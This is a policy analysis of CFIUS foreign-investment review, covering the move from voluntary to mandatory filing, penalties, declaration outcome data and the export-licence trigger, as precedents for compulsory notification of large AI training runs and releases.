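# Mandatory Filing and the Search for Unfiled Deals at CFIUS as Precedents for Compulsory AI Notification

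## How CFIUS worked when filing was voluntary

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. For more than forty years it relied almost entirely on companies to report their deals voluntarily. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) made some filings mandatory and ordered a search for deals that nobody had filed. Governments face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), where they can wait for developers to report their largest models or require them to do so. The usefulness of CFIUS as a guide to that choice depends partly on how badly the voluntary system failed, and the evidence on that is thinner than the 2018 reform might suggest.

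CFIUS has jurisdiction over "covered transactions", which until 2018 meant mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could put a US business under foreign control. FIRRMA added some real estate deals and some smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. If CFIUS finds a risk in a deal, it can agree or impose conditions, such as limits on who may see a technology, or refer the deal to the President, who may suspend or prohibit it, or order a buyer who has already closed to sell. Presidents rarely use these powers. The Congressional Research Service, in *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), counted 11 prohibitions in the Committee's history, two of which the government never enforced. More often the parties accept conditions (25 cases in 2025) or abandon the deal (7 cases).

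President Ford created CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment and report on it, but gave it no power to block deals. Congress gave the President that power in 1988 and established the Committee in statute in 2007. None of these steps created a general duty to file.

### Why parties filed, and why some did not

Under the old system, the parties to a deal sent CFIUS a long-form filing called a notice, which opened a review of up to 30 days. An investigation of up to 45 days could follow, then 15 days for the President to decide. *FDI Oversight* (Land, Busbee and Long, 2023) noted that parties report most of the deals CFIUS sees.

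Parties that filed voluntarily received safe harbour, meaning CFIUS could not reopen a deal it had cleared, outside narrow exceptions. According to an overview from WITA (2024), a Washington trade association, filing is the only way to get a legal guarantee against a forced sale or imposed conditions. CFIUS could open a review of an unfiled deal on its own initiative at any time, before or after closing.

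A simple model shows when this bargain works. Let *r* be the chance that CFIUS would object to a deal if it reviewed it, and *d* the chance that it would review an unfiled deal. Let *c* be the cost of filing (lawyers, delay, disclosure; there was no filing fee until 2020), *B* the loss if CFIUS objects before closing, and *L* the larger loss if it objects afterwards and the buyer has to sell in a hurry. On average, filing costs the parties *c* + *rB* and not filing costs them *drL*. Filing is better for them only when *r*(*dL* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

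Suppose *B* is $10 million, *L* is $40 million and *c* is $0.5 million. If CFIUS finds half of all unfiled deals, a deal with a one-in-five chance of an objection is cheaper to file ($2.5 million, against $4 million if left unfiled), while a deal with a one-in-a-hundred chance is cheaper to leave unfiled ($0.2 million, against $0.6 million if filed). This suits the regulator, because the risky deals are filed and the harmless ones are not. If CFIUS finds only one unfiled deal in ten, the risky deal becomes much cheaper to leave unfiled ($0.8 million, against $2.5 million if filed). Because *dL* is now smaller than *B*, the incentive not to file also grows with the risk of an objection. The figures are invented, and the model leaves out lenders and repeat investors, who also value a clean record. Still, safe harbour attracts risky deals only if there is a decent chance of discovery without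 it.

The buyer and seller also face different losses. Floyd (2025) argues in *Take the Money and Run* that an owner who sells the whole business has little reason to file, because by the time CFIUS objects, the seller has the money and the buyer faces the penalties. In the model's terms, the seller's *L* is close to zero. Floyd was writing about the filings that are still voluntary today, and he relies on legal analysis and a hypothetical sale, so it is hard to know how many sellers have behaved this way. Buyers can also limit this behavior, because either party may file and a buyer who fears a forced sale can refuse to close without clearance.

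Some parties misjudged the risk. Floyd cites the dating app Grindr, whose Chinese buyer later had to sell it. Nobody had filed, although the law firm Pillsbury wrote afterwards that the users' personal data was a fairly clear source of concern. Floyd infers that the parties did not expect trouble. If he is right, they misunderstood what CFIUS cared about, and a clearer rule might have helped more than a harsher penalty. The criteria left room for honest mistakes. One statutory factor is the domestic production that national defence requires, and Floyd asks how a concrete company could know how much concrete that is.

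### What Congress found wanting in 2018

The record only partly supports the idea that Congress introduced compulsory filing because voluntary filing had let dangerous deals through. In FIRRMA's opening findings, Congress cited the growth in the Committee's workload and said that the security landscape and the riskiest kinds of investment had changed, but it did not mention voluntary filing.

The administration's complaint was mostly about jurisdiction. Heath Tarbert, a Treasury official, told the Senate Banking Committee in January 2018 that CFIUS kept learning of worrying deals it had no power to review (*Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert Assistant Secretary of the Treasury*). Some investors took stakes that gave them influence but not control, and some seemed to design their deals that way on purpose. CFIUS could review the purchase of a business next to a sensitive military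 base, but not the purchase of bare land where someone could build one. A duty to file would not have helped, because filing does not bring a deal under CFIUS's jurisdiction.

The best evidence on unfiled deals comes from *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. Between 2011 and 2016, the covered transactions that CFIUS reviewed rose 55 percent, from 111 to 172, while the staff assigned to the work rose 11 percent, from 82 to 91. Officials told GAO that they kept up with filed deals but had less time than they wanted to look for unfiled ones. One agency examined 2,683 potential unfiled deals in 2016, about 38 percent more than in 2014. Most unfiled deals had already closed by the time they became public, which made it harder to fix any problem.

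That number came from one official and counts deals that the agency looked at, most of which may have been harmless or outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. Officials disagreed about how many unfiled deals deserved a review. At a U.S. Senate hearing before the reform passed, one member asked how many cases CFIUS was missing beyond the 250 or so it received that year, and what kinds of cases they were. GAO's interviews did not produce an answer.

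Congress knew that unfiled deals could escape review and that the agencies lacked the staff to look for them, but not how much harm this had caused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018), some policymakers wanted a mandatory approval process, while others wanted to keep the Committee's existing focus. The officials and experts GAO interviewed disagreed about whether to make review of every covered deal compulsory, and many pointed to the extra work. Congress chose compulsory filing for only a limited class of deals and a dedicated search for unfiled ones. CFIUS still describes its process as "largely voluntary".

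### Training runs, weights and release

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. During the run, computers adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on its training material. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies.

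Release means making a model available outside the developer. The developer can give a few partners access, let customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer who publishes the weights cannot get the copies back.

### Five kinds of duty

People often say that developers should "report" or "disclose" to the government, but these words can refer to quite different legal duties. The table applies five of these duties to an imaginary developer.

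| Duty | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Can the developer go ahead without an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification duty | A particular event, such as a training run above a compute threshold | A public authority | Yes |
| Licence or approval | A wish to do something that the law otherwise forbids | A public authority | No |
| Registration | Being a certain kind of company, or having a certain kind of product | A public authority, which keeps a list | Usually, once it is on the list |
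| Incident report | Something going wrong, such as a theft of weights | A public authority | There is nothing to wait for |
| Published disclosure | A date or an event that the law names | Everyone | Yes |

A registration gives the authority a list of companies or products, but it need not show what any of them is doing this month. A notification concerns one event, so the authority can learn from it that a particular training run is about to start. Developers can give notice of a training run because they plan it, but they can report an accident only afterward. An authority that receives only incident reports will therefore learn nothing of a dangerous model until something has happened. A published disclosure has the widest audience and usually the least detail, because companies won't publicize their security weaknesses. CFIUS can ask for much more because the law bars it, with limited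 exceptions, from publishing what parties file.

Of these duties, only the licence requires an authority's approval. Much of the argument over notification is about whether it would turn into a licence.

### When a duty to notify becomes an approval

CFIUS combines a duty to notify with a waiting period, which is the hard case. Where filing is now compulsory, the parties must file at least 30 days before completion. In a U.S. Treasury example, a company acquires 25 percent of another on July 1 but defers its right to control the business until CFIUS has finished. The last day to file is still June 1, because the transfer of the shares counts as completion.

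On paper this is a notification duty, because the parties have to file and wait but do not need approval. They may file a short form called a declaration, and CFIUS can then clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion, or open its own review. From 2022 to 2024, CFIUS cleared 70 percent of declarations, compulsory and voluntary together, and asked for a full notice on 23 percent.

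To Floyd, a "request" from a body that can investigate a deal and ultimately prevent it looks compulsory. Parties who comply face a 45-day review, perhaps another 45 days of investigation and then 15 for the President, so a 30-day wait can become 135 days, not counting the time it takes to prepare the notice. Parties could instead close the deal after the 30 days, but the buyer would then own the business without safe harbour, and the Committee would already have said it wants to know more. In the model above, *d* was a guess and is now close to 1, and few buyers with much money at stake would take that risk.

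The length of the wait matters less than the legal effect of the authority's silence at the end of it, and how much the notifier could lose if the authority acts later. If the notifier is permanently free to proceed once the period runs out, the duty is still a notification, even if the wait is long. If the authority can extend the period, or reverse the act afterwards, causing the notifier heavy losses, a careful company will wait for clearance whether or not the law requires it. The same rule can therefore work as an approval requirement for a company with a lot to lose and remain a formality for one with little at stake.

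An AI law might require 30 days' notice before a release. If the agency can only read what it receives, the developer loses just a month. If the agency can also order a developer to withdraw a model, a company that sells access to its model will want clearance before building a business on it, much as a foreign buyer wants clearance for an acquisition. The threat of later action matters less to a developer who plans to publish the weights, because no order can bring them back once they are out. To stop such a release, the agency would need the power to refuse it beforehand.

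## The mandatory declaration: who must file, when and at what penalty

According to the U.S. Treasury, FIRRMA requires parties to file when a foreign government is acquiring a "substantial interest" in certain types of US business. For deals involving companies that make critical technology, the law lets CFIUS decide whether to require declarations, which deals to cover and what test to apply.

The law was signed in August 2018, and CFIUS used that discretion in October to issue a pilot programme. The pilot made declarations compulsory for certain investments in US businesses that worked with critical technology in a list of industries. It ran until February 12, 2020. Permanent regulations replaced it the next day, keeping much of the pilot and putting the foreign-government duty into effect. On October 15, 2020, Treasury replaced the industry list with the export licence test, under which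 a filing is compulsory if exporting the US firm's critical technology to the investor would require US government authorisation.

The main trigger for compulsory filing therefore changed within two years of the first version, without another vote in Congress. A trigger written into the statute, as a compute threshold might be, is harder to correct. However, the quick revision left an outdated example in the regulation, which still treats a company as exempt from filing because it makes nothing specifically for the listed industries. That stopped being a valid reason in October 2020.

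### Two routes into the duty

The current rule is section 800.401 of title 31 of the federal regulations, available online as eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*. Both routes to a mandatory filing begin with a "TID U.S. business" (short for technology, infrastructure and data), which is a company that works with critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Health records on a million people would usually qualify as sensitive personal data, as would genetic test results on far fewer.

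Under the foreign-government route, an investor must file if it is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID business and a foreign state already has a substantial interest in the investor. The regulations set the thresholds at 25 percent of the votes in the US business and 49 percent of the votes in the investor. National and regional governments of the same country count together. A port operator that is 60 percent state-owned must file before buying 30 percent of a US company that runs critical infrastructure. If the state owns 40 percent of the operator, this route does not apply, even though the state may have considerable influence over it.

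The critical technology route has no such minimum for the investor's stake in the US business. The business must produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop a critical technology that would need an export authorisation to be sent to the investor or one of the larger shareholders behind it. The investor must also gain control or make a smaller investment that comes with certain rights. In one of the regulation's examples, buying 4 percent of a manufacturer with the right to appoint a board observer counts as a covered investment. An existing shareholder who buys no new shares can also have to file if a change in its rights gives it control or the access that comes with a covered investment.

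These routes leave out some deals that worried CFIUS in the past. When a Chinese company bought Grindr, the concern was the personal data of the app's users. Under today's rule, the buyer would have had to file only if a foreign state held at least 49 percent of it, or if the app contained technology that could not be exported to the buyer without a licence. Sensitive personal data on its own triggers the duty only when a foreign government has a large enough stake in the investor.

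The regulation also has the parties use the export control lists as they stood at an early fixed point in the deal, such as the day they signed a binding agreement. In another of the regulation's examples, a foreign company agrees to buy 10 percent of a US business along with two board seats, and the government then adds one of the business's products to the US Munitions List, which covers defence articles. The parties do not have to file, although CFIUS may still have the power to review the deal. This rule gives the parties certainty, and it means that a new listing does not trigger the duty to file for deals already signed.

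### Who is exempt

Investors from a few allied countries get the broadest exemption. CFIUS has named Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as "excepted foreign states", mainly because they share intelligence and cooperate on defence with the United States. To qualify, an investor from one of them must also pass tests on matters such as where it is incorporated, where it mainly does business and who owns it. An investor that passes can take control of a critical technology company without a compulsory filing, though CFIUS can still review the purchase. The foreign-government trigger for compulsory filing also does not apply to an excepted state's own government.

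Many investors from these countries file anyway, either because they fail the tests or because they want safe harbour. They accounted for 21 declarations in the Committee's 2025 count by country.

Investment funds are exempt if a general partner that is not foreign manages them exclusively and any foreign investors on the fund's advisory board have only limited rights. A foreign investor in an exempt fund may still need to file if the deal gives that investor something more. In the regulation's example, a fund buys 10 percent of a critical technology company and need not file, but one of its foreign investors receives non-public technical information about the company, so that investor's indirect stake requires a declaration. A fund manager who checks only the fund's own position could easily miss this.

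Other exemptions cover purchases of certified US airlines and, on the critical technology route, technology that qualifies for a few specified export licence exceptions. An investor on that route is also exempt if it holds its stake through a company that has a US security clearance and operates under a government-approved agreement to limit foreign influence, in which case a security agency is already monitoring the owner.

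The statute also lets CFIUS waive the filing requirement for an investor backed by a foreign government if the investor shows that it has a history of cooperating with the Committee and that the government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no waivers in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

### The deadline and the four answers

Parties can meet the deadline of 30 days before completion by filing either a declaration or a full notice. A declaration should generally be no longer than five pages and has no fee, while a full notice is much longer and generally has one.

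CFIUS can give four answers after its 30-day assessment, each with different consequences. If it clears the deal, the parties can complete at once with safe harbour. If it says it cannot reach a conclusion on the basis of the declaration, an answer practitioners call a "shrug", the parties can also complete at once, but without safe harbour. They may then file a notice to seek it.

If CFIUS asks for a full notice, the parties have no permission to complete the deal early. The fourth possible response is for CFIUS to open a review itself. It did not do this for any declaration submitted from 2018 to 2025, presumably because parties usually comply when asked for a notice.

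Parties cannot shorten the wait by submitting an incomplete filing. If CFIUS rejects a filing or lets the parties withdraw it, they must wait at least 30 days after resubmitting to complete the deal, unless the official who runs the Committee's staff agrees in writing to an earlier date.

### One deal from signing to completion

Suppose a privately owned French company agrees to buy 20 percent of a US sensor maker and get a seat on its board. Sending the sensor technology to France would need an export licence. The parties sign on June 1, 2026 and hope to complete the deal on July 15.

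| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 1 | The parties sign. Later additions to the export control lists will not affect whether they have to file. |
| June 15 | They submit a declaration, on the last day that allows completion on July 15. |
| June 22 | CFIUS accepts the declaration and starts its 30-day assessment. |
| July 15 | Thirty days have passed since the parties filed. |
| July 21 | The assessment ends and CFIUS gives its answer. |

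The example allows a week between submission on June 15 and acceptance on June 22 because CFIUS took an average of 6.87 days to accept a declaration in 2025, up from 4.2 days in 2024. The filing deadline is counted from submission, but the assessment starts only at acceptance. Read literally, the rule would therefore let these parties complete the deal on July 15, six days before they hear from CFIUS. Few parties would want to, because they filed to get an answer. Still, the duty guarantees CFIUS only 30 days' warning, slightly less than it needs to respond.

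If CFIUS clears the deal on July 21, the parties can complete that day, less than a week later than planned. If CFIUS instead requests a full notice, the parties have to write one, and CFIUS usually comments on a draft before it accepts the final version. If it accepts the notice on September 1, the review can last until October 15, an investigation until the end of November and the President's decision until the middle of December. A government shutdown would push these dates back, because the Committee's deadlines are suspended while it has no funding. Three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 suspended them for more than 120 days in total.

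Parties who expect CFIUS to request a notice can save time by filing one from the start. Let *q* be the chance that a declaration fails to settle the matter, and *T* the number of days CFIUS takes over a notice. Starting with a declaration takes 30 + *qT* days on average, and starting with a notice takes *T*. The declaration is quicker only if *q* is less than 1 − 30/*T*, which is one in three for a deal that would clear in a 45-day review. In 2025 CFIUS asked for a notice on 26 percent of declarations and could not conclude action on another 8 percent on the basis of the declaration. An average declaration therefore had roughly a one-in-three chance of not giving the parties safe harbour, and its expected time saving over a 45-day review was close to zero.

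This calculation leaves out the fee and the weeks of work that a notice requires, both of which favour trying a declaration first. It also treats all deals alike. A deal between close allies involving well-understood technology is much more likely than average to clear on a declaration, a sensitive deal is much less likely to, and the parties usually know which kind they have.

### The penalty for not filing

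Under the pilot programme, a person who failed to file could face a civil penalty up to the value of the deal (CustomsMobile, *Penalties*, 2018). The 2020 regulations set the maximum at $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Penalty Provisions, Provision of Information, Negotiation of Mitigation Agreements, and Other Procedures* (2024), issued in November 2024 and effective from December 26, raised the maximum to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

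The rule raised the maximum penalty only for deals worth less than $5 million. The maximum for a $40 million deal is still $40 million, but a foreign investor who puts $1 million into a start-up without filing now risks a $5 million penalty, up from $1 million. The increase matters for young technology companies, where early stakes are small and an investor may get access to important technology for little money.

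The parties to the deal must file, so the seller can face a penalty as well as the buyer. This partly answers Floyd's worry about owners who sell the whole business, but only if the parties believe CFIUS will impose the penalty.

The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) noted that CFIUS had yet to announce a penalty for any missed compulsory filing. In its report for 2023, CFIUS described several investigations into missed compulsory filings. Some ended in formal findings of non-compliance, but none in a penalty. In 2024 CFIUS completed two more investigations and issued one formal finding. It imposed five penalties that year, four for breaking agreements that parties had made with the Committee and one for false statements in a filing. For 2025 CFIUS reported two formal findings of non-compliance with the filing duty and, according to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, no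 civil penalties.

That makes at least five formal findings in three years, with no publicly known fine. The U.S. Treasury's press release *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* nevertheless listed enforcement of the mandatory filing rules among the year's highlights.

There may be good reasons for leniency. CFIUS said that it had considered the facts of each 2023 case, and that those cases led Treasury to publish guidance on what counts as the completion date. This suggests that some parties had misread the rule, perhaps by counting back from the transfer of rights rather than shares. Fining people for an honest mistake about an unclear rule does little for compliance and could discourage parties from coming forward. CFIUS received its first voluntary disclosure of a possible missed filing in 2023, and has received more since.

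In the previous section's model, let *F* be the penalty that parties expect to pay if CFIUS discovers a deal they should have filed. The average cost of not filing then rises from *drL* to *drL* + *dF*. Without a penalty, the harmless deal was cheaper to leave unfiled even when CFIUS found half of all unfiled deals. At that detection rate, filing becomes cheaper if *F* is more than $0.8 million. If CFIUS finds only one unfiled deal in ten, *F* has to be more than $5.6 million to make filing cheaper for the harmless deal and more than $17 million for the risky one.

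A maximum penalty equal to the value of the deal can reach those figures for large transactions. The expected penalty also depends on what CFIUS does when it finds a missed filing, and so far it has only issued a finding. A company that considered only the expected penalty would put *F* close to zero. Yet companies do file, and some report their own failures. They may expect CFIUS to become stricter, want to avoid a formal finding that could damage their next application, or have lawyers who advise them to obey the law. Nobody knows how many companies fail to file, because the annual reports include no estimate of missed filings.

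### What the numbers show

CFIUS published its annual report for 2025 on August 7, 2026. It contains the full series on declarations since the pilot programme began.

| Year | Declarations | Cleared | No conclusion | Full notice requested | Rejected or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 94 | 35 | 32 | 26 | 1 |
| 2020 | 126 | 81 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 | 12 | 30 | 2 |
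| 2022 | 154 | 90 | 14 | 50 | 0 |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 | 11 | 36 | 1 |
| Total | 923 | 594 | 110 | 212 | 7 |

The totals here are the sums of CFIUS's yearly rows. They differ from the totals CFIUS prints, which are 925 declarations and 214 requests for a notice.

Before 2020 only a limited class of deals could use the short-form declaration, and CFIUS cleared just 37 of 114, about a third. Its most common response was that it could not reach a conclusion. In 2020 the form became available for any covered transaction, and the share cleared rose to 64 percent. Some of the improvement probably came from CFIUS and the filers learning how to use the new form. The mix of deals also changed, because parties with simple, low-risk transactions could now choose a declaration as a cheap way to get safe harbour.

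The share of declarations that CFIUS cleared then fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025, while the share that led to a request for a full notice rose from 15 to 26 percent. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggested that parties may have tried the short form on deals that needed a notice, or that CFIUS may have become more demanding. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also cannot show whether compulsory declarations did worse than voluntary ones, because CFIUS does not report outcomes separately for each.

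### Why 51 is too low

Parties said that 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory, up from 36 in each of the two previous years. These figures are the closest thing to an official count of mandatory filings, but they are too low, mainly because they cover only declarations.

Parties who have to file may submit a full notice instead of a declaration. *CFIUS Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2024 Released* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes this as common because compulsory filings tend to involve the more sensitive businesses. The break-even calculation above also supports this choice, since a company that expects hard questions has little to gain from spending 30 days on a declaration that will probably lead to a notice anyway. Chinese investors, who tend to face the closest scrutiny, submitted 33 notices and only 5 declarations in 2025, while Japanese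 investors submitted 23 notices and 18 declarations.

CFIUS does not publish the number of notices that parties had to file, but a rough comparison suggests it could be large. In 2025 CFIUS reviewed 166 filings involving US critical technology companies, more than three times the 51 compulsory declarations. Many of the 166 were probably voluntary, since the investors may have been exempt or exporting the technology to them may not have required a licence.

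Because the count of 51 relies on the parties' own statements, it could be too high or too low. It omits filings that companies wrongly thought were voluntary and includes doubtful cases that cautious companies called mandatory. It also omits deals that parties should have filed but did not.

### Why most filings are still voluntary

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, made up of 207 notices and 140 declarations. The 51 compulsory declarations are 15 percent of that total. For most filings to be compulsory, at least 123 of the 207 notices, or about 59 percent, would also have had to be compulsory. That is possible on the published figures but unlikely. Both grounds for mandatory filing require a TID business, and 181 of the 347 filings did not involve a critical technology company. Those could be compulsory only if a foreign government backed the investor. The total also counts some deals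 twice, because a deal that moves from a declaration to a notice is counted as both. A National Law Review article puts the number of distinct deals at about 274.

The main reason is the narrow scope of the duty. A foreign company with no state owner does not have to file when it buys a US business that has no licensed technology, whatever else that business does. Real estate deals never require a filing, even when the land is next to a military base. Safe harbour still gives the parties to many of these deals a reason to file, as it did before 2018.

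The 89 voluntary declarations in 2025 suggest that companies find the short form useful even when they don't have to file. FIRRMA gave companies an easier way to get safe harbour at the same time as it compelled some of them to file, and in the model a lower *c* encourages filing just as a penalty does. This makes it hard to judge what compulsion has achieved. Companies would surely have filed some of the 51 compulsory declarations voluntarily, especially once a five-page form was enough, but the annual reports don't show how many.

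## Using export control lists to decide who must file

An export control list names goods, software and technical knowledge that companies may not send to some or all foreign countries without a government licence. The US State Department keeps the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers items with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2020, CFIUS, which has no list of its own, has used other agencies' lists both to define most critical technologies and to decide which foreign investors in a critical technology company must file.

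### Why Treasury gave up industry codes

Before October 2020, an investment in a critical technology company required a filing only if the company used the technology in one of 27 industries or designed it specifically for one. Treasury identified the industries by their codes in the North American Industry Classification System, which statisticians use to sort businesses. According to Dechert's *CFIUS Publishes Proposed Rule to Change Mandatory Declaration Requirements*, the industries included missiles, tanks, space vehicles, semiconductors, batteries and petrochemicals.

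The codes were a poor legal test. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Would Broaden CFIUS Mandatory Notification Requirements* pointed out that no official source assigns codes to companies, the descriptions often overlap, and a company might have more than one code. Two lawyers could give the same start-up different codes and disagree about whether its investors had to file.

Treasury proposed the export licence test in May 2020 in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), published in the Federal Register. It cited public comments, national security considerations and more than a year of experience with compulsory declarations, and said the new test "leverages the national security foundations of the established export control regimes". Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. A licence requirement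 therefore already reflects a judgement about a particular recipient having a particular technology, while an industry code describes only the US company.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the change would catch more deals or fewer. Skadden's *CFIUS Continues Active 2020 With Proposed Rule Modifying Mandatory Declarations* (2020) described an expansion beyond specific industries, while Dechert described a narrowing. Both were partly right, because dropping the industry condition brought in critical technology companies outside the 27 industries, while adding the licence condition released investors from countries that can receive the technology freely. A post on LexBlog therefore predicted fewer compulsory filings from US allies and relatively more from countries such as China, and Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Says Farewell to NAICS, Hello to Export Licensing in Mandatory Declarations* predicted much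 the same.

The published figures suggest that the duty narrowed overall. Parties submitted 94 declarations under the pilot programme in 2019 but described 36 a year as compulsory in 2023 and 2024, even though the duty by then also covered some government-backed investors. Part of the fall could come from parties choosing full notices instead, or from exemptions that Treasury added in February 2020.

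Commenters generally supported the change but objected to details, and the Treasury Department replied to them in the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). One commenter wanted the test to cover only shareholders with at least 50 percent of an investor's votes, instead of 25 percent. Treasury refused because a smaller shareholder could still have significant influence over the US business and its technology. Another complained that it is not always clear who "primarily" directs an investment fund, which affects whose nationality counts. Treasury kept the wording because it expected the parties would generally know.

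Treasury also considered the cost to small companies. It found that foreign investors had acquired stakes of at least 10 percent in 832 US businesses in 2018, and that 576 of those deals were worth less than $50 million. It expected little extra cost, reasoning that companies with critical technologies already know about export controls, or should. Nobody commented on that point. The assumption fits a sensor maker with overseas customers better than a software start-up that has never thought of itself as an exporter.

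### Applying the test to a deal

The parties begin by classifying what the US company makes or develops. The definition of critical technologies in section 800.215 of the CFIUS regulations includes everything on the Munitions List. It includes an item on the Commerce list only if Commerce controls the item under an international agreement, such as one on missile technology, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. The definition also covers certain nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a category that can include technologies not yet on any list.

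Next they identify the investor who is gaining control or a covered investment, and anyone who holds 25 percent or more of that investor's votes, directly or indirectly. Several rules stop owners from avoiding the 25 percent threshold. If the same foreign state controls two companies that each hold 15 percent of the investor, the parties add the stakes together. A majority owner of a company is also treated as holding that company's full stake in the investor. If a parent company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 30 percent of the investor, the regulation treats the parent as holding 30 percent, rather than the 18 percent that multiplying the two stakes would give.

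If a general partner runs a fund, however, the parties look at who owns the general partner, not at who supplied the money. Contributing 40 percent of the fund's capital does not make a limited partner count, though that partner may have a separate duty to file, as in the previous section's fund example.

The parties then ask whether exporting the technology to each of these people would need authorisation from the State Department, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They determine a company's country by its principal place of business and an individual's by nationality. They treat the person as the end user, so a buyer that faces special restrictions of its own may trigger the duty to file even if its country would not. No export has to take place. As Cooley's *CFIUS Final Rule Leverages Export Control Principles* (2020) noted, the test covers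 releasing software or technology to a foreign person anywhere. This includes releasing it in a conversation with a foreign engineer in Ohio.

The regulation's fourth example shows why the buyer's owners matter. A company in Country F buys all of a US manufacturer, and a national of Country G holds 25 percent of the buyer's votes. The manufacturer could export its technology to Country F without a licence, but not to Country G. The parties must file because of the Country G shareholder, but they would not have to if that shareholder held 24 percent.

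### The three exceptions that lift the duty

Export rules often waive the licence that an export would normally need, but CFIUS ignores most of these waivers when deciding who must file. In the fifth example in its regulations, a company in Country G invests in a US designer of critical technology. Exporting the technology to Country G normally needs a licence, but a Commerce Department exception for shipments to certain countries allows it without one. The parties still have to file. Exemptions from State Department licensing never remove the duty to file.

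Only three Commerce exceptions remove the duty to file, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Final Regulations Revising Declaration Requirement for Certain Critical Technology Transactions* (2020). One covers many encryption products (ENC), another covers certain largely unrestricted technology and software (TSU), and part of a third allows exports to a group of close allies (STA). Treasury said it chose them on national security grounds but did not elaborate. The STA exception matters most to ordinary investors from allied countries. In the previous section's timetable, the French buyer of a US sensor maker had to file only because none of these exceptions applied.

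An exception has to cover every combination of technology and person that would otherwise need a licence. Suppose a US company makes a sensor and an encryption program, both of which need a licence for Country F and Country G. Its buyer is in Country F and has a 30 percent shareholder from Country G. An exception then has to cover both products for the buyer and both for the shareholder, which makes four combinations.

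| Technology | Buyer in Country F | 30 percent shareholder from Country G |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | STA applies | No exception applies |
| Encryption program | ENC applies | ENC applies |

The parties have to file because of the sensor and the shareholder from Country G, although an exception covers the other three combinations.

The US company must also have done everything the exception requires before an export. For some encryption products, it only has to classify the product itself. For others, it must send Commerce a classification request and wait 30 days. Treasury does not require paperwork that comes after an export, such as half-yearly reports. A start-up that never sent the request because it never exported anything can therefore leave its foreign investor with a filing duty that the request would have removed.

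### The date that counts

The protection for deals already signed, illustrated by the regulation's sixth example (the Munitions List deal in the previous section), was not in Treasury's proposal. A commenter asked for it because export controls can change with immediate effect. Treasury thought parties could usually foresee their position at completion, but accepted that some changes were outside their control.

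The final rule takes its date from the earliest of several events, including completion, a binding agreement and a public offer for the shares. Strictly, that date settles only which technologies are critical. The text gives no date for the other half of the test, which is whether exporting the technology to the investor would need a licence. If Commerce drops the licence requirement for the investor's country between signing and completion, the parties can argue that they no longer have to file, and CFIUS can argue that they still do. This gap gained practical importance when Commerce later changed its treatment of AI models at short notice.

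### What CFIUS gains and loses by borrowing lists

The lists give parties a more certain answer than industry codes did. Exporters have to classify their products anyway, and a company that is unsure can ask Commerce for a ruling, whereas it had nobody to ask about its industry code. Deciding whether a filing is required still takes work, and Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advised parties to analyse critical technology early in a deal because the compulsory filing rules still depend on it. A start-up that raises money from ten foreign investors may have to make the decision ten times, because each investor has its own country and its own owners.

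CFIUS's filing requirement also updates without new CFIUS rules. When Commerce adds a technology to its export control list for a reason that counts under CFIUS's rules, foreign investors in companies that make it may have to file from that day. Specialists in the technology write the entry, and CFIUS contributes to the process that identifies emerging technologies.

But the lists can lag far behind the technology. Soon after the pilot programme began in late 2018, Commerce proposed 14 categories of emerging technology for new controls, including artificial intelligence. Edelman, Rothberg and Savare warned AI companies in *What Artificial Intelligence Companies Must Know to Comply With New Export Policies* that listing could bring them under compulsory CFIUS filing. Commerce first listed AI model weights in January 2025, more than six years after the proposal. The delay was partly because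 a control has to describe an item precisely enough for an exporter to recognise it, which is hard when the technology is still changing.

Export controls also address a narrower set of risks than CFIUS does. Commerce considers whether a foreign recipient should have a particular item, but a foreign owner can cause harm without receiving any technology, for example by closing the only US factory that makes a part the military needs. If the part is easy to make, Commerce has no reason to put it on its list. CFIUS can still review the purchase, but the parties have no duty to report it.

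The link to nationality is easier to justify. The same laser company poses different risks when owned by a Norwegian pension fund than when owned by a Chinese defence contractor, and a rule that ignored the difference would collect many filings about harmless deals. The test's weakness is how it measures nationality. An investor based in Singapore with five unrelated Chinese shareholders, each holding 20 percent, is treated as Singaporean because no shareholder reaches 25 percent. If the five are acting together, the parties should add up their stakes, but CFIUS may have no way of knowing that they are.

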